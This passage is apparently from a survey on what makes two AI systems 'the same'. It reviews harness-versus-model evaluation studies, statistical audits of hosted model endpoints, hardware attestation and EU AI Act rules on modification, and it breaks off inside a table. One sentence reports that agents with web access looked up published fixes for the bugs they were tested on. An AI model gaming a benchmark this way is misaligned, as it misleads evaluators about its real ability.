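Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* and came to a different conclusion. They tested eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, with three trials each. Every model ran in Terminus-2, a harness that works with any model, and in its own developer's harness (Codex for the GPT models, Claude Code for Claude and Gemini CLI for Gemini). In a statistical model that allowed for the difficulty of each benchmark, the gap between the best and worst model was 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 5.2 times the gap of 0.087 between the best and worst harness.

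The harness still had an effect. The strongest pattern Shi and colleagues found in their scores was general ability, and the next separated every run in a developer's own harness from every run in Terminus-2. But the design provides little evidence about interactions between model and harness. Codex ran only GPT models, so if it suits them especially well, the analysis counts this as a merit of Codex.

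Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, asked whether changing the harness affects results more than rerunning the same test does. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model a single command-line tool and does not manage its history. The main tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, with the 45 hardest in one set and 447 of the rest in another. Two smaller checks covered spreadsheets and data analysis.

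Liu and Han counted flips, meaning tasks that pass in one run and fail in another. On the 45 hard tasks, a plain rerun flipped 13 per cent of the outcomes at the median, and so did a change of harness. Changing the model flipped 26 per cent. A given model also edited nearly the same files under all three harnesses. In eight of twelve comparisons on the larger set, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than five points between two harnesses. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were 0.2 points apart, although Claude Code begins every request with about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions and mini-SWE-agent with about 800. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that reliability over a long task is a property of the controller.

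The exceptions depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by eight to nine points on the larger set, probably because of a limit on the length of each reply. When a reply reaches the limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. OpenCode had 34 trials end at the limit, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit increased its successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146, though this gain could be chance (p = 0.076). With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks but by less than two on the larger set.

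Cost varied more than pass rate. GLM-5.3-Flash solved 41 of 90 hard tasks in Claude Code and 36 in OpenCode, but each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. Two configurations can therefore have nearly the same pass rate and still be quite different products for the customer.

### Why the results differ

The choice of models explains much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues picked three models because their scores on a coding leaderboard were nearly equal (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), so the model part was bound to be small. It was bound to be large for Shi and colleagues, who deliberately mixed the largest models with small ones such as GPT-5-nano. Yao and colleagues' scores show how sensitive the split is. The table applies the arithmetic of the invented grid to both teams' published scores, using only the 274 general tasks from Harness-Bench.

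| Scores | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 3 models | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Yao and colleagues, all 10 models | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| The same without Qwen3.8-27B | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| The same without Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B | 31% | 28% | 41% |

Removing one weak model, Gemma, from the nine compared cuts the model's share from 71 to 31 per cent. Whether models or harnesses seem to matter more therefore depends partly on which models are compared. Zhang and colleagues limit their thesis to models of comparable ability, but they admit that they judge comparability from leaderboards whose scores already depend on harnesses.

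The choice of harnesses matters in the same way. Zhang and colleagues' minimal harness deliberately leaves out features, while Liu and Han used three products that many programmers rely on and whose worst faults have presumably been fixed. In Harness-Bench, most of the harness part comes from one weak harness, Nanobot. With the eight stronger models, the harness part is 1.7, but it falls to 0.2 without Nanobot.

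Some of the measured effect comes from the adapter, the code that connects a harness to a benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness, using the same model, scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal adapter and 73.4 per cent with a full one. A tester who had only the first score would blame the harness for a fault in the adapter. Shi and colleagues guarded against a related problem by checking that their version of each benchmark gave results that matched the original's.

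Rerun noise can also look like a harness effect. Liu and Han cite ten runs of one unchanged configuration on SWE-bench Verified whose scores differed by up to six points. In their own first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap on its own. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

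Noise cannot explain all of the gap between harnesses. If the office tasks of Liu and colleagues flipped as often as the hard coding tasks, five identical harnesses would show a gap of about three points between best and worst by chance alone, but the median gap they found was 8.6. But both they and Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so the interaction in their results includes an unknown amount of noise. Zhang and colleagues ran each combination twice, and none of their nine pairs of runs differed by more than one point, which is unusually steady. If seven tasks in 100 flipped at random, about the lowest rate Liu and Han found on their larger set, two runs would typically differ by two or three points.

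These studies suggest that switching between well-made, properly connected harnesses usually changes success on coding tasks by a few points, while the gap between a strong model and a weak one is many times larger. Those few points are enough to change the ranking of models of similar strength. Particular pairings of model and harness can also perform very badly, as Qwen3.8-27B did in Goose, and these failures can't be predicted from the average result of either the model or the harness.

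### Reasoning effort and the edge of the configuration

The configuration view also counts settings as part of the system, and the most important of these is reasoning effort. Opus 5 has five effort levels. The narrow view treats effort as a background condition, like a prompt, so Opus 5 is one model at every level, while the configuration view counts five systems. The configuration view fits better when someone wants to know what they will get for a given price, because effort affects both quality and cost. When the question is what the weights could do at their best, running the five levels amounts to five attempts to measure the same model's best performance.

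Default reasoning effort differs between models, so using the defaults does not put them on an equal footing. Shi and colleagues used each provider's default, which was medium for GPT-5.4 and high for Claude Opus 4.6, and they warn that public leaderboards often report GPT-5.4 at extra-high effort. Two rankings could therefore place GPT-5.4 differently even though both were based on the same weights.

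A setting may also have different effects in different harnesses. When Liu and Han switched off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score on the hard tasks fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2.2 in Claude Code and 3.4 in OpenCode. There were only 45 hard tasks, so the 11-point drop amounts to five tasks and is only suggestive. They also found that Claude Code was requesting extra-high effort from the Qwen models but the serving software ignored the request, so a report that copied the setting from the harness would have misstated the configuration that ran.

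It is hard to say where the configuration ends. In early runs by Liu and Han, agents had access to the web, and in 312 of 439 trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models they looked up the published fix for the bug they were supposed to repair. Of the scored trials in which they did so, 96 per cent passed, against 71 per cent of those that never used the network. Gorinova and colleagues cite more than 200,000 runs in which the computing resources given to each test and the random seed changed the pass rate while the model and harness stayed the same. If a score belongs only to the model and harness together because both affect it, then by the same reasoning it belongs only to the combination of model, harness, network rules, container and seed.

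Frequent updates make this worse. Liu and Han cite a finding that popular harnesses get more than two new releases a day. Taken strictly, the configuration view implies that tests run a week apart almost never evaluate the same system, just as the narrow view implies that one more training step makes a new model. Liu and Han treated a range of Claude Code releases as one harness. They had some evidence for this, since Opus 5 scored within one task of its usual result on the 45 hard tasks with a release from a year earlier. An evaluator who holds the configuration view needs a similar rule for which changes are too small to matter, and has to test that rule.

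### An experiment that would settle the matter

The deciding question is whether the ranking of models changes more between harnesses than between repeated runs. A suitable experiment would run every model in every harness, including Codex with Claude models and Claude Code with GPT models. The testers would choose models by a rule that does not depend on leaderboards, such as price and release date, and report close and distant models separately. They would use harnesses that people work with, each with a full adapter and a frozen version. They would repeat each combination at least three times, to separate noise from interaction between model and harness, and run it at two or more effort levels.

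The experiment would have to be large. According to Liu and Han, 445 tasks are enough to detect a difference of about five points 80% of the time. The detectable difference shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so detecting a two-point difference would take nearly 3,000 tasks, and SWE-bench Verified has only 500.

If the interaction between model and harness were no larger than the noise, a model's lead in one harness would hold in others, and evaluators could keep calling some models better than others. If it were clearly larger, a ranking would be valid only for the harness used to produce it. The closest existing evidence comes from Liu and Han's larger task set, on which four models ran in all three harnesses. The gap between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent did not differ significantly from model to model (p = 0.06), but the gaps involving OpenCode did (p ≤ 0.002). Much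 of that variation comes from Qwen3.8-27B, whose replies OpenCode cut short. The experiment should therefore also test a version of each harness with such faults repaired, to show how much of the interaction is a lasting fit between model and harness and how much would disappear with the next release.

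## The view that two systems are the same if they behave the same

A customer of a hosted model can only send questions and read the answers. On the behavioural view, two systems are the same if they give the same answers to the same questions. Because models sample their answers, "the same answers" has to mean the same probability for each answer. If one endpoint has a 60 per cent probability of answering "47" when asked for a random number, the other must have it too, and the probabilities must also match for every other answer and every other question.

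On this view, a copy of gpt-oss-120b with its hidden units shuffled is the same system as the original because it gives the same answers. A new release of a harness is also the same system as the old one if it never changes a result, whereas on the configuration view it is a different system. The main attraction of judging by behavior is that an outsider can test whether two systems are the same without the provider's help.

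### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this idea into a statistical test. An auditor picks a set of prompts and compares answers from a reference, P, with answers from an endpoint, Q. The reference can be the published weights of an open-weights model running on the auditor's own machine, or the same endpoint at an earlier date if the auditor wants to know whether it has changed. The null hypothesis is that P = Q, meaning that both sources give every possible answer to every prompt in the set with the same probability. The auditor keeps this hypothesis unless there is enough evidence against it.

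The auditor collects answers from the reference and the endpoint at the same settings and uses the maximum mean discrepancy to measure how far apart the two collections are. This is the average similarity between pairs of reference answers, plus the average similarity between pairs of endpoint answers, minus twice the average similarity between a reference answer and an endpoint answer. If the two sources are the same, answers are as similar across the collections as within them, so the result is close to zero.

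Suppose the prompt is a request for a random colour. The reference returns red, red, red and blue, and the endpoint returns blue, blue, blue and green. Two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. Three of the six pairs of reference answers match, which gives 0.5, and the endpoint's answers also give 0.5. Of the 16 pairs made of one reference answer and one endpoint answer, 3 match, which gives 0.1875. The distance is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.1875 = 0.625.

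A permutation test shows how often chance alone would produce a distance as large as 0.625. If P = Q, it makes no difference which source an answer came from, so the auditor can shuffle the eight answers and split them into two new groups of four. Of the 70 possible splits, 10 give a distance of at least 0.625, so the p-value is 10/70, or 0.14, and the difference could easily be luck. With eight answers from each source in the same proportions, only 186 of 12,870 splits reach the observed distance. The p-value falls to 0.014, and the auditor would reject the null hypothesis at the usual 5 per cent level.

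Long answers almost never match exactly, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token. If each word is one token, "the sky is blue today" and "the sea is blue today" match in four places out of five. The measure does not capture how tokens combine. If one source answers "red red" or "blue blue" with equal probability, and the other answers "red blue" or "blue red" with equal probability, the distance between them is zero although they never give the same answer. Gao and colleagues accept this weakness because the measure needs far fewer samples than the alternatives that avoid it.

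They tried the test on altered copies of five open models, using 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage and an average of ten answers per prompt. The median power, the probability of detecting a difference that exists, was 77.4 per cent. Power was much lower for copies at 16-bit precision, which differ least from the originals.

In the summer of 2024, "Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, at nine providers. An endpoint passed if its answers were consistent with those of Meta's own weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision. Eleven failed, including all four at Perplexity and three at Amazon. The answers from Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The providers have probably replaced most of these endpoints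 since. Percy Liang, who co-wrote the paper, is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the providers tested, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and adds that no provider saw the results before publication.

One likely cause of the failures is quantization, storing the weights at lower precision. A model with 70 billion weights fills 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so a host can run the smaller copy on fewer chips. Rounding the weights slightly shifts the scores for the next token, and each token depends on those before it, so a small shift early in a long answer can lead to a different text. Gao and colleagues did not establish what the failing hosts had done, and they list watermarks, fine-tuning and wrongly implemented settings as other possibilities. Quantization also does not always produce a detectable difference, and only Together AI disclosed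 using it.

### When an honest host looks dishonest

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined how well such methods catch a provider that secretly serves a cheaper model. The power of the equality test fell below 0.2 on smaller models, so an auditor would miss more than four in five of those substitutions. The test is weaker still when an endpoint does not always answer with the same model.

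Conversely, they found that ordinary differences between hosts can look like substitution. Even with greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the token with the top score, the answers never matched exactly. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* cites work that traces such variation to how servers handle load. A busy server processes requests in larger batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The order matters because computers round after each addition. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100, but 0.4 + 0.4 gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. If two tokens are almost tied for the top score, such a difference can change which one the software picks, and with it the rest of the answer.

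Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, proposed a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint. The auditor generates many answers to the same prompt with the reference model and scores each one by how far down the model's list of likely next tokens its tokens were. The auditor then scores the endpoint's answer the same way and notes where it ranks among the others. If the endpoint serves the reference model, every position is equally likely. Over 200 prompts, about 20 of the endpoint's answers should land in the top tenth, and if 60 do, the endpoint's model or setup differs from the reference. With the same number of paid requests, the test had more power than that of Gao and colleagues in every scenario Zhu, Ye and colleagues tried, including 4-bit copies, fine-tuned models and hidden system prompts.

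Bruckner (2026) describes the cheapest method in *One Token Is Enough*. He asked 165 models for one-word answers to ten simple requests, such as a random number between 1 and 100, in four languages. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own biases. When asked for a number, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47. The pattern of answers serves as a fingerprint, and an auditor accepts an endpoint's claimed identity if its fingerprint is close enough to the reference.

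Bruckner reports an equal error rate of 7.3 per cent, meaning that the method can be set to reject 7.3 per cent of genuine claims and accept the same share of false ones. With about 120 one-word requests the rate is 10.6 per cent. These figures come from comparing two halves of one batch of answers from the same mix of hosts, so they overstate how well the method works for an auditor whose reference comes from another host. When Bruckner compared different hosts, the probability that a genuine pair was closer than a false one fell from 97 to 88 per cent.

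On a scale from 0 to 1, the median distance was 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers, 0.23 between two hosts of one model, and 0.46 between two different models. Ten of 34 pairs of hosts were further apart than the closest 5 per cent of pairs of different models. Only pairs more than 0.46 apart are further apart than two different models typically are, though Bruckner describes all ten that way. The two hosts of one small Llama model were 0.72 apart, and GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure was 0.39 from GPT-4 at OpenAI. Bruckner lists updated weights, permitted quantization and caching as innocent explanations for differences between hosts. Conversely, one endpoint that its vendor marketed as its own proprietary model was indistinguishable from an open-weights Qwen model.

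### How much variation is allowed

If honest hosts differ, an auditor needs to know which differences to accept. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) test the null hypothesis that the named model produced the answers under some legitimate set-up. They run the model on their own machines in 16 to 19 such set-ups per experiment, with different temperatures, sampling limits, penalties for repeating words, system prompts and levels of precision.

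The auditor calculates how surprising each answer from the endpoint is under the named model, compared with a typical answer, and then finds the one temperature that best centres these scores over the whole batch. This removes most of the effect of the host's own settings, because running the model at an unusually high temperature shifts all the scores together. A different model, however, produces individual answers that stay odd at any temperature. The auditor counts the answers that remain more than three standard deviations above typical and flags the endpoint if there are more than the honest set-ups would produce. In one experiment the threshold was 7 out of 200.

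Mei and colleagues tested this on 26 ordinary hosts of two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, and no host was flagged in more than 6.9 per cent of simulated audits. To measure power, they simulated endpoints that answered a tenth of requests with another model. Over 16 combinations of models and test conditions, the median power was 0.99 with 200 requests. Power was lowest when the other model was the previous release of the same model. The tests of Gao and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues, recalibrated to accept the same set-ups, had no power in the main comparisons. A rival team adapted those tests, so the comparison may be unfair to them, but a version closer to Gao and colleagues' original sampling plan did no better. The tests failed because a test that must accept every reasonable temperature, without first correcting for temperature, needs a threshold so high that a partial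 substitution never crosses it.

The range of set-ups depends on a judgement about what counts as the same model, and no statistical method can settle that. Each test uses a different boundary.

| Test | What counts as the named model |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | The published weights at 32-bit or 16-bit precision, with the same decoding settings |
| Zhu and colleagues | A reference model in the expected configuration |
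| Mei and colleagues | Any of 16 to 19 set-ups, including some 8-bit and 4-bit copies |

Gao and colleagues treated an 8-bit copy of a model as a distortion that their test should detect, while Mei and colleagues treat it as a legitimate way to serve the model. The two teams could agree on every fact about a host that serves such a copy and still disagree about whether it serves the model it advertises. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), an audit of relays (services that pass requests on to other providers), uses a narrow standard, as Gao and colleagues did. It defines a false alarm as the rejection of an endpoint that serves the claimed model under the reference configuration, so flagging the same weights in another configuration would not count as a mistake.

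Repetition penalties show how much the result depends on which set-ups count as legitimate. According to earlier measurements by Mei and colleagues, the developer of Qwen3.8-27B applies such a penalty on its own endpoint. When they removed the penalties from the list of legitimate set-ups, the test flagged the developer's endpoint in 27 per cent of audits with short answers. It is implausible that the developer was not serving its own model, and they restored the penalties to the list because real providers use them.

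They treat other features less consistently. The legitimate set-ups include a default system prompt, but one host that documents adding its own prompt was flagged in 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with longer ones. The set-ups also include some 4-bit copies, yet they put real hosts with 4-bit weights in a separate "special" class, which is exempt from their limit on false alarms. Those hosts nearly always passed on short answers. On longer ones, a Gemma host was flagged in 13.5 per cent of audits, though its only known peculiarity was its 4-bit weights.

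Common practice is a reasonable guide to what customers should expect, but a poor definition of identity. Under that definition, if every host moved to 4-bit copies, those copies would become the same model as the original even though neither had changed. Harding and Sharadin's fixed-point rule has the same weakness. An auditor can instead base the range on the developer's recommended precision and settings, as Artificial Analysis does when it compares hosts. This is more stable, but it is still a choice, and a developer could recommend a very wide range.

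An auditor also has to choose which aspect of behaviour to compare. Gao and colleagues note that if each answer is scored only by whether it passes an automatic check, two endpoints count as the same whenever their accuracy is equal. Their own measure, the distance between two endpoints' answers, explained about 39 per cent of the variation in accuracy gaps on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Some pairs worded their answers very differently and were equally bad at the task. But when the researchers compared whole models by their Wikipedia continuations, Llama-3.1 8B and Llama-3.1 70B were one of the hardest pairs to tell apart, although the larger has almost nine times as many weights. Matching scores may be enough for a benchmark user, but not for someone who has built software around a model's exact style of output.

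### Proof from the hardware

Cai and colleagues concluded that text alone is weak evidence of which model is running and turned to hardware attestation. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The chip computes a checksum of the software and weights it loads and signs it with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. The customer verifies the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the checksum with that of the published weights. If the checksums match, the chip is running the published weights.

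Mathematical proofs that a computation was done correctly would remove the need to trust a chip, but they have been far too slow. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove that a network with 68 million weights had computed one prediction correctly. That network is about a thousandth the size of a 70-billion-weight model. Attestation adds much less delay, though it still slows the model somewhat and requires hosts to adopt suitable hardware.

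Companies now sell model hosting in trusted execution environments (TEEs), where the hardware signs a statement of what software is running. Tinfoil (2026), one such host, presents this as an answer to customers who wonder whether a host has quietly quantized a model or shortened the input it accepts. The proof depends on the hardware being secure, since anyone who extracted the signing key could sign false statements. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) considers using TEEs to monitor AI deployments and thinks it unclear whether their security assumptions are acceptable.

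Attestation identifies a system by its contents, as the weights and configuration views do, rather than by its behaviour. A host with a 4-bit copy would fail the checksum, even if no customer could notice any difference, unless the verifier had approved that copy. Deciding which copies to approve raises the same question as choosing the legitimate set-ups for *API-TAIL*. A matching checksum does not guarantee matching answers, because batch sizes can still vary on an attested chip, but attestation does remove the uncertainty about what is running. For closed models, it could also show, without revealing the weights, that a provider served one unchanging file, which behavioural tests can only suggest.

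### Sameness has to carry over

Identity is transitive, meaning that if A is the same system as B, and B is the same system as C, then A is the same system as C. This rule can fail if systems count as the same whenever their scores don't differ significantly. Suppose three systems each answer 1,000 questions, and A gets 50 per cent right, B 53 per cent and C 56 per cent. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 2.2 points, so a gap has to reach about 4.4 points to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The six-point gap between A and C would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred if they were equally good. A would therefore count as the same system as B, and B as the same system as C, but A and C would count as different systems.

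The natural reply is that this confuses sameness with evidence for it. On the behavioural view, two systems are the same if their probabilities are equal, and equality is transitive. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. With 5,000 questions each, the three-point gap between A and B would also be significant, and the puzzle would disappear.

Requiring exactly equal probabilities fixes the logical problem, but exact equality is so rare that the view would hardly ever count two systems as the same. A 16-bit copy differs slightly from the 32-bit original, and the same host may give different probabilities at quiet and busy times. An auditor who asked enough questions would find a difference in almost every case, so the verdict would depend mainly on how many questions the auditor's budget allowed.

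Allowing a small difference makes the view usable but brings back the puzzle in a form that more data cannot resolve. Suppose two systems count as the same if their true accuracy differs by no more than four points. Then a system with a true accuracy of 53 per cent is the same as one at 50 and one at 56, but those two are not the same as each other. More elaborate measures of distance have the same problem. Gao and colleagues state that their distance obeys the triangle inequality, under which the distance from A to C is never more than the sum of the distances from A to B and from B to C. However, they define it as a squared distance, which can violate the inequality. For example, points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line have squared distances of 1 between neighbours and 4 between the ends. The square root does obey the inequality, but A and C can still be up to twice the tolerance apart when each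 is within the tolerance of B.

A better reply is to compare every system with one fixed reference and never with each other. If B is the reference, A and C both pass, and the category "serves model B" has clear membership. No chain can form, because a system that passes does not become the next reference. Mei and colleagues and Artificial Analysis both do this. But two hosts can both count as serving B while one scores six points higher than the other, so a customer who relies on the shared name to choose between them has been misled.

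Evaluators should apply one system's score to another only if the two have been compared directly. If A was tested and B passed a comparison with A, A's score may be a fair estimate for B. If C then passes a comparison with B, C must still be compared with A before anyone quotes A's score for it. Otherwise, a host could round the weights a little more every few months and keep the original score indefinitely, as long as each version passed a comparison with the one before.

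### Prompts that nobody tried

Two systems may agree on every prompt an auditor sends and differ on others. Gao and colleagues found that Groq's version of Llama-3.1 8B passed their test on Wikipedia passages and general instructions but failed on programming problems, while Fireworks' version passed on Wikipedia passages and failed on the other two. Gao and colleagues' null hypothesis covers only the prompts the auditor selects, so strictly a pass means "the same for this task". Zhu and colleagues define equality over all possible prompts, which is closer to what people mean by the same system, but they too can only test a sample.

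One answer to this worry is that changes tend to affect responses even to unrelated prompts. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on programming data, the test could detect the change from Wikipedia continuations alone more than half the time, after only 42 training steps. General training alters the whole network, so responses to a few ordinary prompts give evidence about responses to others. This does not hold for changes outside the weights. Adding a classifier that blocks questions about toxins does not change any answers about Wikipedia passages, so an auditor who used only such passages would count the model as the same system with or without the classifier.

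Random sampling gives a more general answer. Suppose an auditor could always tell whether two systems differ on a given prompt. If 300 prompts drawn at random from a service's real traffic showed no difference, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that the systems differ on fewer than 1 per cent of such prompts. That is good enough for most customers. But if the service receives a million requests a day, nearly 10,000 of them could still get a different answer, possibly including those that matter most for safety. The result also stops applying when the traffic changes.

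Bruckner argues that a provider who matched a model's answers on arbitrary everyday prompts would in effect be running that model, and would save nothing by the deception. This is a good argument about providers who cheat, but it is weaker for accidental differences, which don't come from trying to save money.

Two systems could respond identically to every prompt and still differ in the risk they pose. Suppose one endpoint puts a perfect filter, like Harding and Sharadin's, in front of a model that has learned how to make a toxin, and another serves a model that never learned it. Both refuse every question about making the toxin, so on the behavioural view they are the same system. That may satisfy a customer, because the two products will never differ in use, but only the first model would be dangerous if someone stole its weights.

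## The view that sameness depends on purpose and on legal obligations

A customer would call the two endpoints in that last example the same, but someone guarding the weights against theft would not. The fourth view accepts both answers because it ties sameness to what a system is for and what people require of it. Two systems with unrelated weights can then count as the same system, and a system can become a different one even if its weights don't change. Ferrario (2025) gives the most exact version of this view in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*.

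### From aeroplanes to AI systems

Philosophers have long doubted that there are clear conditions for when an artifact, a thing people make for a purpose, remains the same thing. In the best-known puzzle, sailors replace the planks of the Ship of Theseus one by one until no original plank is left, and it is hard to say whether they still have the same ship. On the strictest answer, an artifact stays the same only if it keeps exactly the same parts, but then replacing a car's tyre would make it a different car.

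Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas proposed a looser answer in 2009. On their account, two artifacts belong to the same kind if they have the same function. They are the same artifact of that kind if they also share an operational principle (the rules by which the parts work together) and a normal configuration (the arrangement engineers agree best suits that principle). An aeroplane and a rocket both fly, but on different principles, so they cannot be the same flying artifact.

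Ferrario adapts this to AI. He defines a system's techno-function as what its designers built it to do and with what inputs, such as predicting credit risk from financial data. AI systems with the same techno-function often have no operational principle in common, because what counts as working properly depends on the setting. Doctors in intensive care need reasons for a prediction, while users of a spam filter mostly do not. AI systems also lack a standard layout. Ferrario therefore uses trustworthiness in place of both the operational principle and the standard layout.

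A system's trustworthiness profile is the list of commitments it has to meet in its setting, which Ferrario calls contracts. One contract might require accuracy above 90 per cent, and another a false positive rate of at most 7.5 per cent in every demographic group. The system can have any design that meets the contracts. Its trustworthiness level is a number that measures how well it meets them at a given time. In Ferrario's simplest example, the only contract concerns accuracy, and the level is 1 when accuracy is at least 90 per cent, 0.5 when it is between 70 and 90, and 0 when it is lower.

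### The two criteria

Ferrario counts a system as the same at two dates if and only if its techno-function, profile and level are the same on both. Two systems at one time are the same, by his account, if and only if they share all three at that time. Requiring equal levels, rather than similar ones, keeps the relation transitive.

The 2025 definition also assumes that both systems went into service at the same moment, which would rule out comparing a new product with an established one. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) omits this assumption.

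The formula for identity over time conflicts with one of Ferrario's examples. A bug in a fitness app gives some users worse workout plans, and the app's level falls. Engineers replace the model, keep the profile, and restore the original level. By the formula, the app is the same before the bug and after the repair, since all three features match, but Ferrario concludes that it did not persist. His conclusion requires the app to have functioned properly for the whole time between the two dates, a condition he mentions in his commentary but leaves out of the formula.

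### A retrained triage system and two face scanners

Ferrario illustrates identity over time with a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into low and high priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease hits older patients hardest, so the patients no longer resemble those in the system's training data. For about a month, the provider retrains the model overnight on new hospital data. It also adds constraints to reduce unfairness between age groups, and explanations of the form "if this patient were ten years older, the priority would be high". The hospital's own engineers make further changes. The provider insists that the system is the same and its accuracy is stable, but many clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment.

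By Ferrario's criterion, the clinicians are probably right. The fairness constraints and the new explanations alter the profile, so the system is no longer the same one unless the original contracts already provided for them. Ferrario also argues that the retraining probably reflects a fall in the level, but this argument is weaker because accuracy holds steady in his own description of the case.

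The example of identity at one time concerns two face-recognition systems, A and B, which one vendor offers to two European airports. Both use the same open-source models to find and classify faces, and both passed the same tests with the same accuracy. A is faster, and the vendor charges much more for it. The authorities reply that a few moments make no difference to passengers already queuing, and that A and B are therefore the same product. The vendor points to its own "system operational adequacy" index, on which A scores higher.

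Whether A and B are the same system depends here on whether speed belongs in the profile. If it does not, A and B have the same profile and presumably the same level, so they are one system. If it does, they are one system when the level is coarse enough to give both the same value, and two when A's level is higher. The criterion alone cannot settle the dispute, because the vendor and the authorities disagree about whether speed belongs in the profile. But the authorities can use it to decide what to write into the tender before the bids arrive.

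### When a change makes a new system in law

The European Union's AI Act contains a legal counterpart to the criterion for identity over time. Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, the provider, usually the company that developed it, must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping. High-risk uses include border control, hiring and critical infrastructure. After the sale, the provider must keep monitoring whether the system complies.

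Article 3(23), which Ferrario quotes, defines a "substantial modification" as a change after the system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Recital 128, part of the Act's preamble, says that a system changed in this way should count as "a new AI system" and undergo a new conformity assessment. Its examples of changes that may affect compliance include a new operating system or software architecture. Changes that the provider planned and had assessed in advance do not make a new system.

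In the triage case, the provider could have kept its certificate by describing the nightly retraining and its limits in the original assessment. Two providers could make identical changes and get different answers about whether their systems were still the same, because only one had described the changes beforehand. Ferrario doubts that any provider can foresee every acceptable change, especially with generative systems. He also expects some providers to exploit vague wording to avoid the cost of reassessment.

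Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that an organisation that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system can itself become the provider under Article 25(1), with all of a provider's duties. The hospital's engineers might therefore also have made the hospital responsible for a new system.

Providers do not yet have to apply these rules. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the EU has moved the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and the deadline for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The European Commission's AI Office was still writing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). It is not yet clear how large a change has to be to count as substantial.

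Ferrario argues that the Act in effect applies his criterion, with intended purpose replacing techno-function and the legal requirements replacing the profile. The match is close but incomplete. Suppose nobody retrains the triage system, and its accuracy falls from 92 to 85 per cent because the patients have changed. On Ferrario's simplest scale the level drops from 1 to 0.5, so the original system no longer exists. Article 3(23) requires a change to the system, and nobody has made one. On a plain reading, the law would treat it as the same system, now performing badly, and the provider's monitoring should reveal the fall. The legal answer is better, because it only makes sense to complain that a system has got worse if it is still the same system.

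### Further training of a general-purpose model

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain its interpretation of these rules. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

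The Commission says that techniques such as distillation (training one model on another's outputs), quantization and merging weights make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins, so it interprets "model" broadly. A model's life cycle starts with the large pre-training run and includes everything the developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release. Two commercial releases that a developer built on one pre-training run would therefore be the same model, even if they had different names and very different scores. The developer must keep the documentation up to date throughout the life cycle and, for the most powerful models, keep assessing and reducing the risks.

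The Commission has a different rule for a company that modifies someone else's model. The company becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). As a rough indicator, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of a fixed threshold. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is the Act's 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so the limit is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other general-purpose models, the threshold is 10²³, which the Commission set in the guidelines, so the limit is about 3.3 × 10²².

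The table applies these rules to a model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, enough for the Act to presume systemic risk.

| Further training | By the original developer | By a company that knows the original figure | By a company that cannot know or estimate it |
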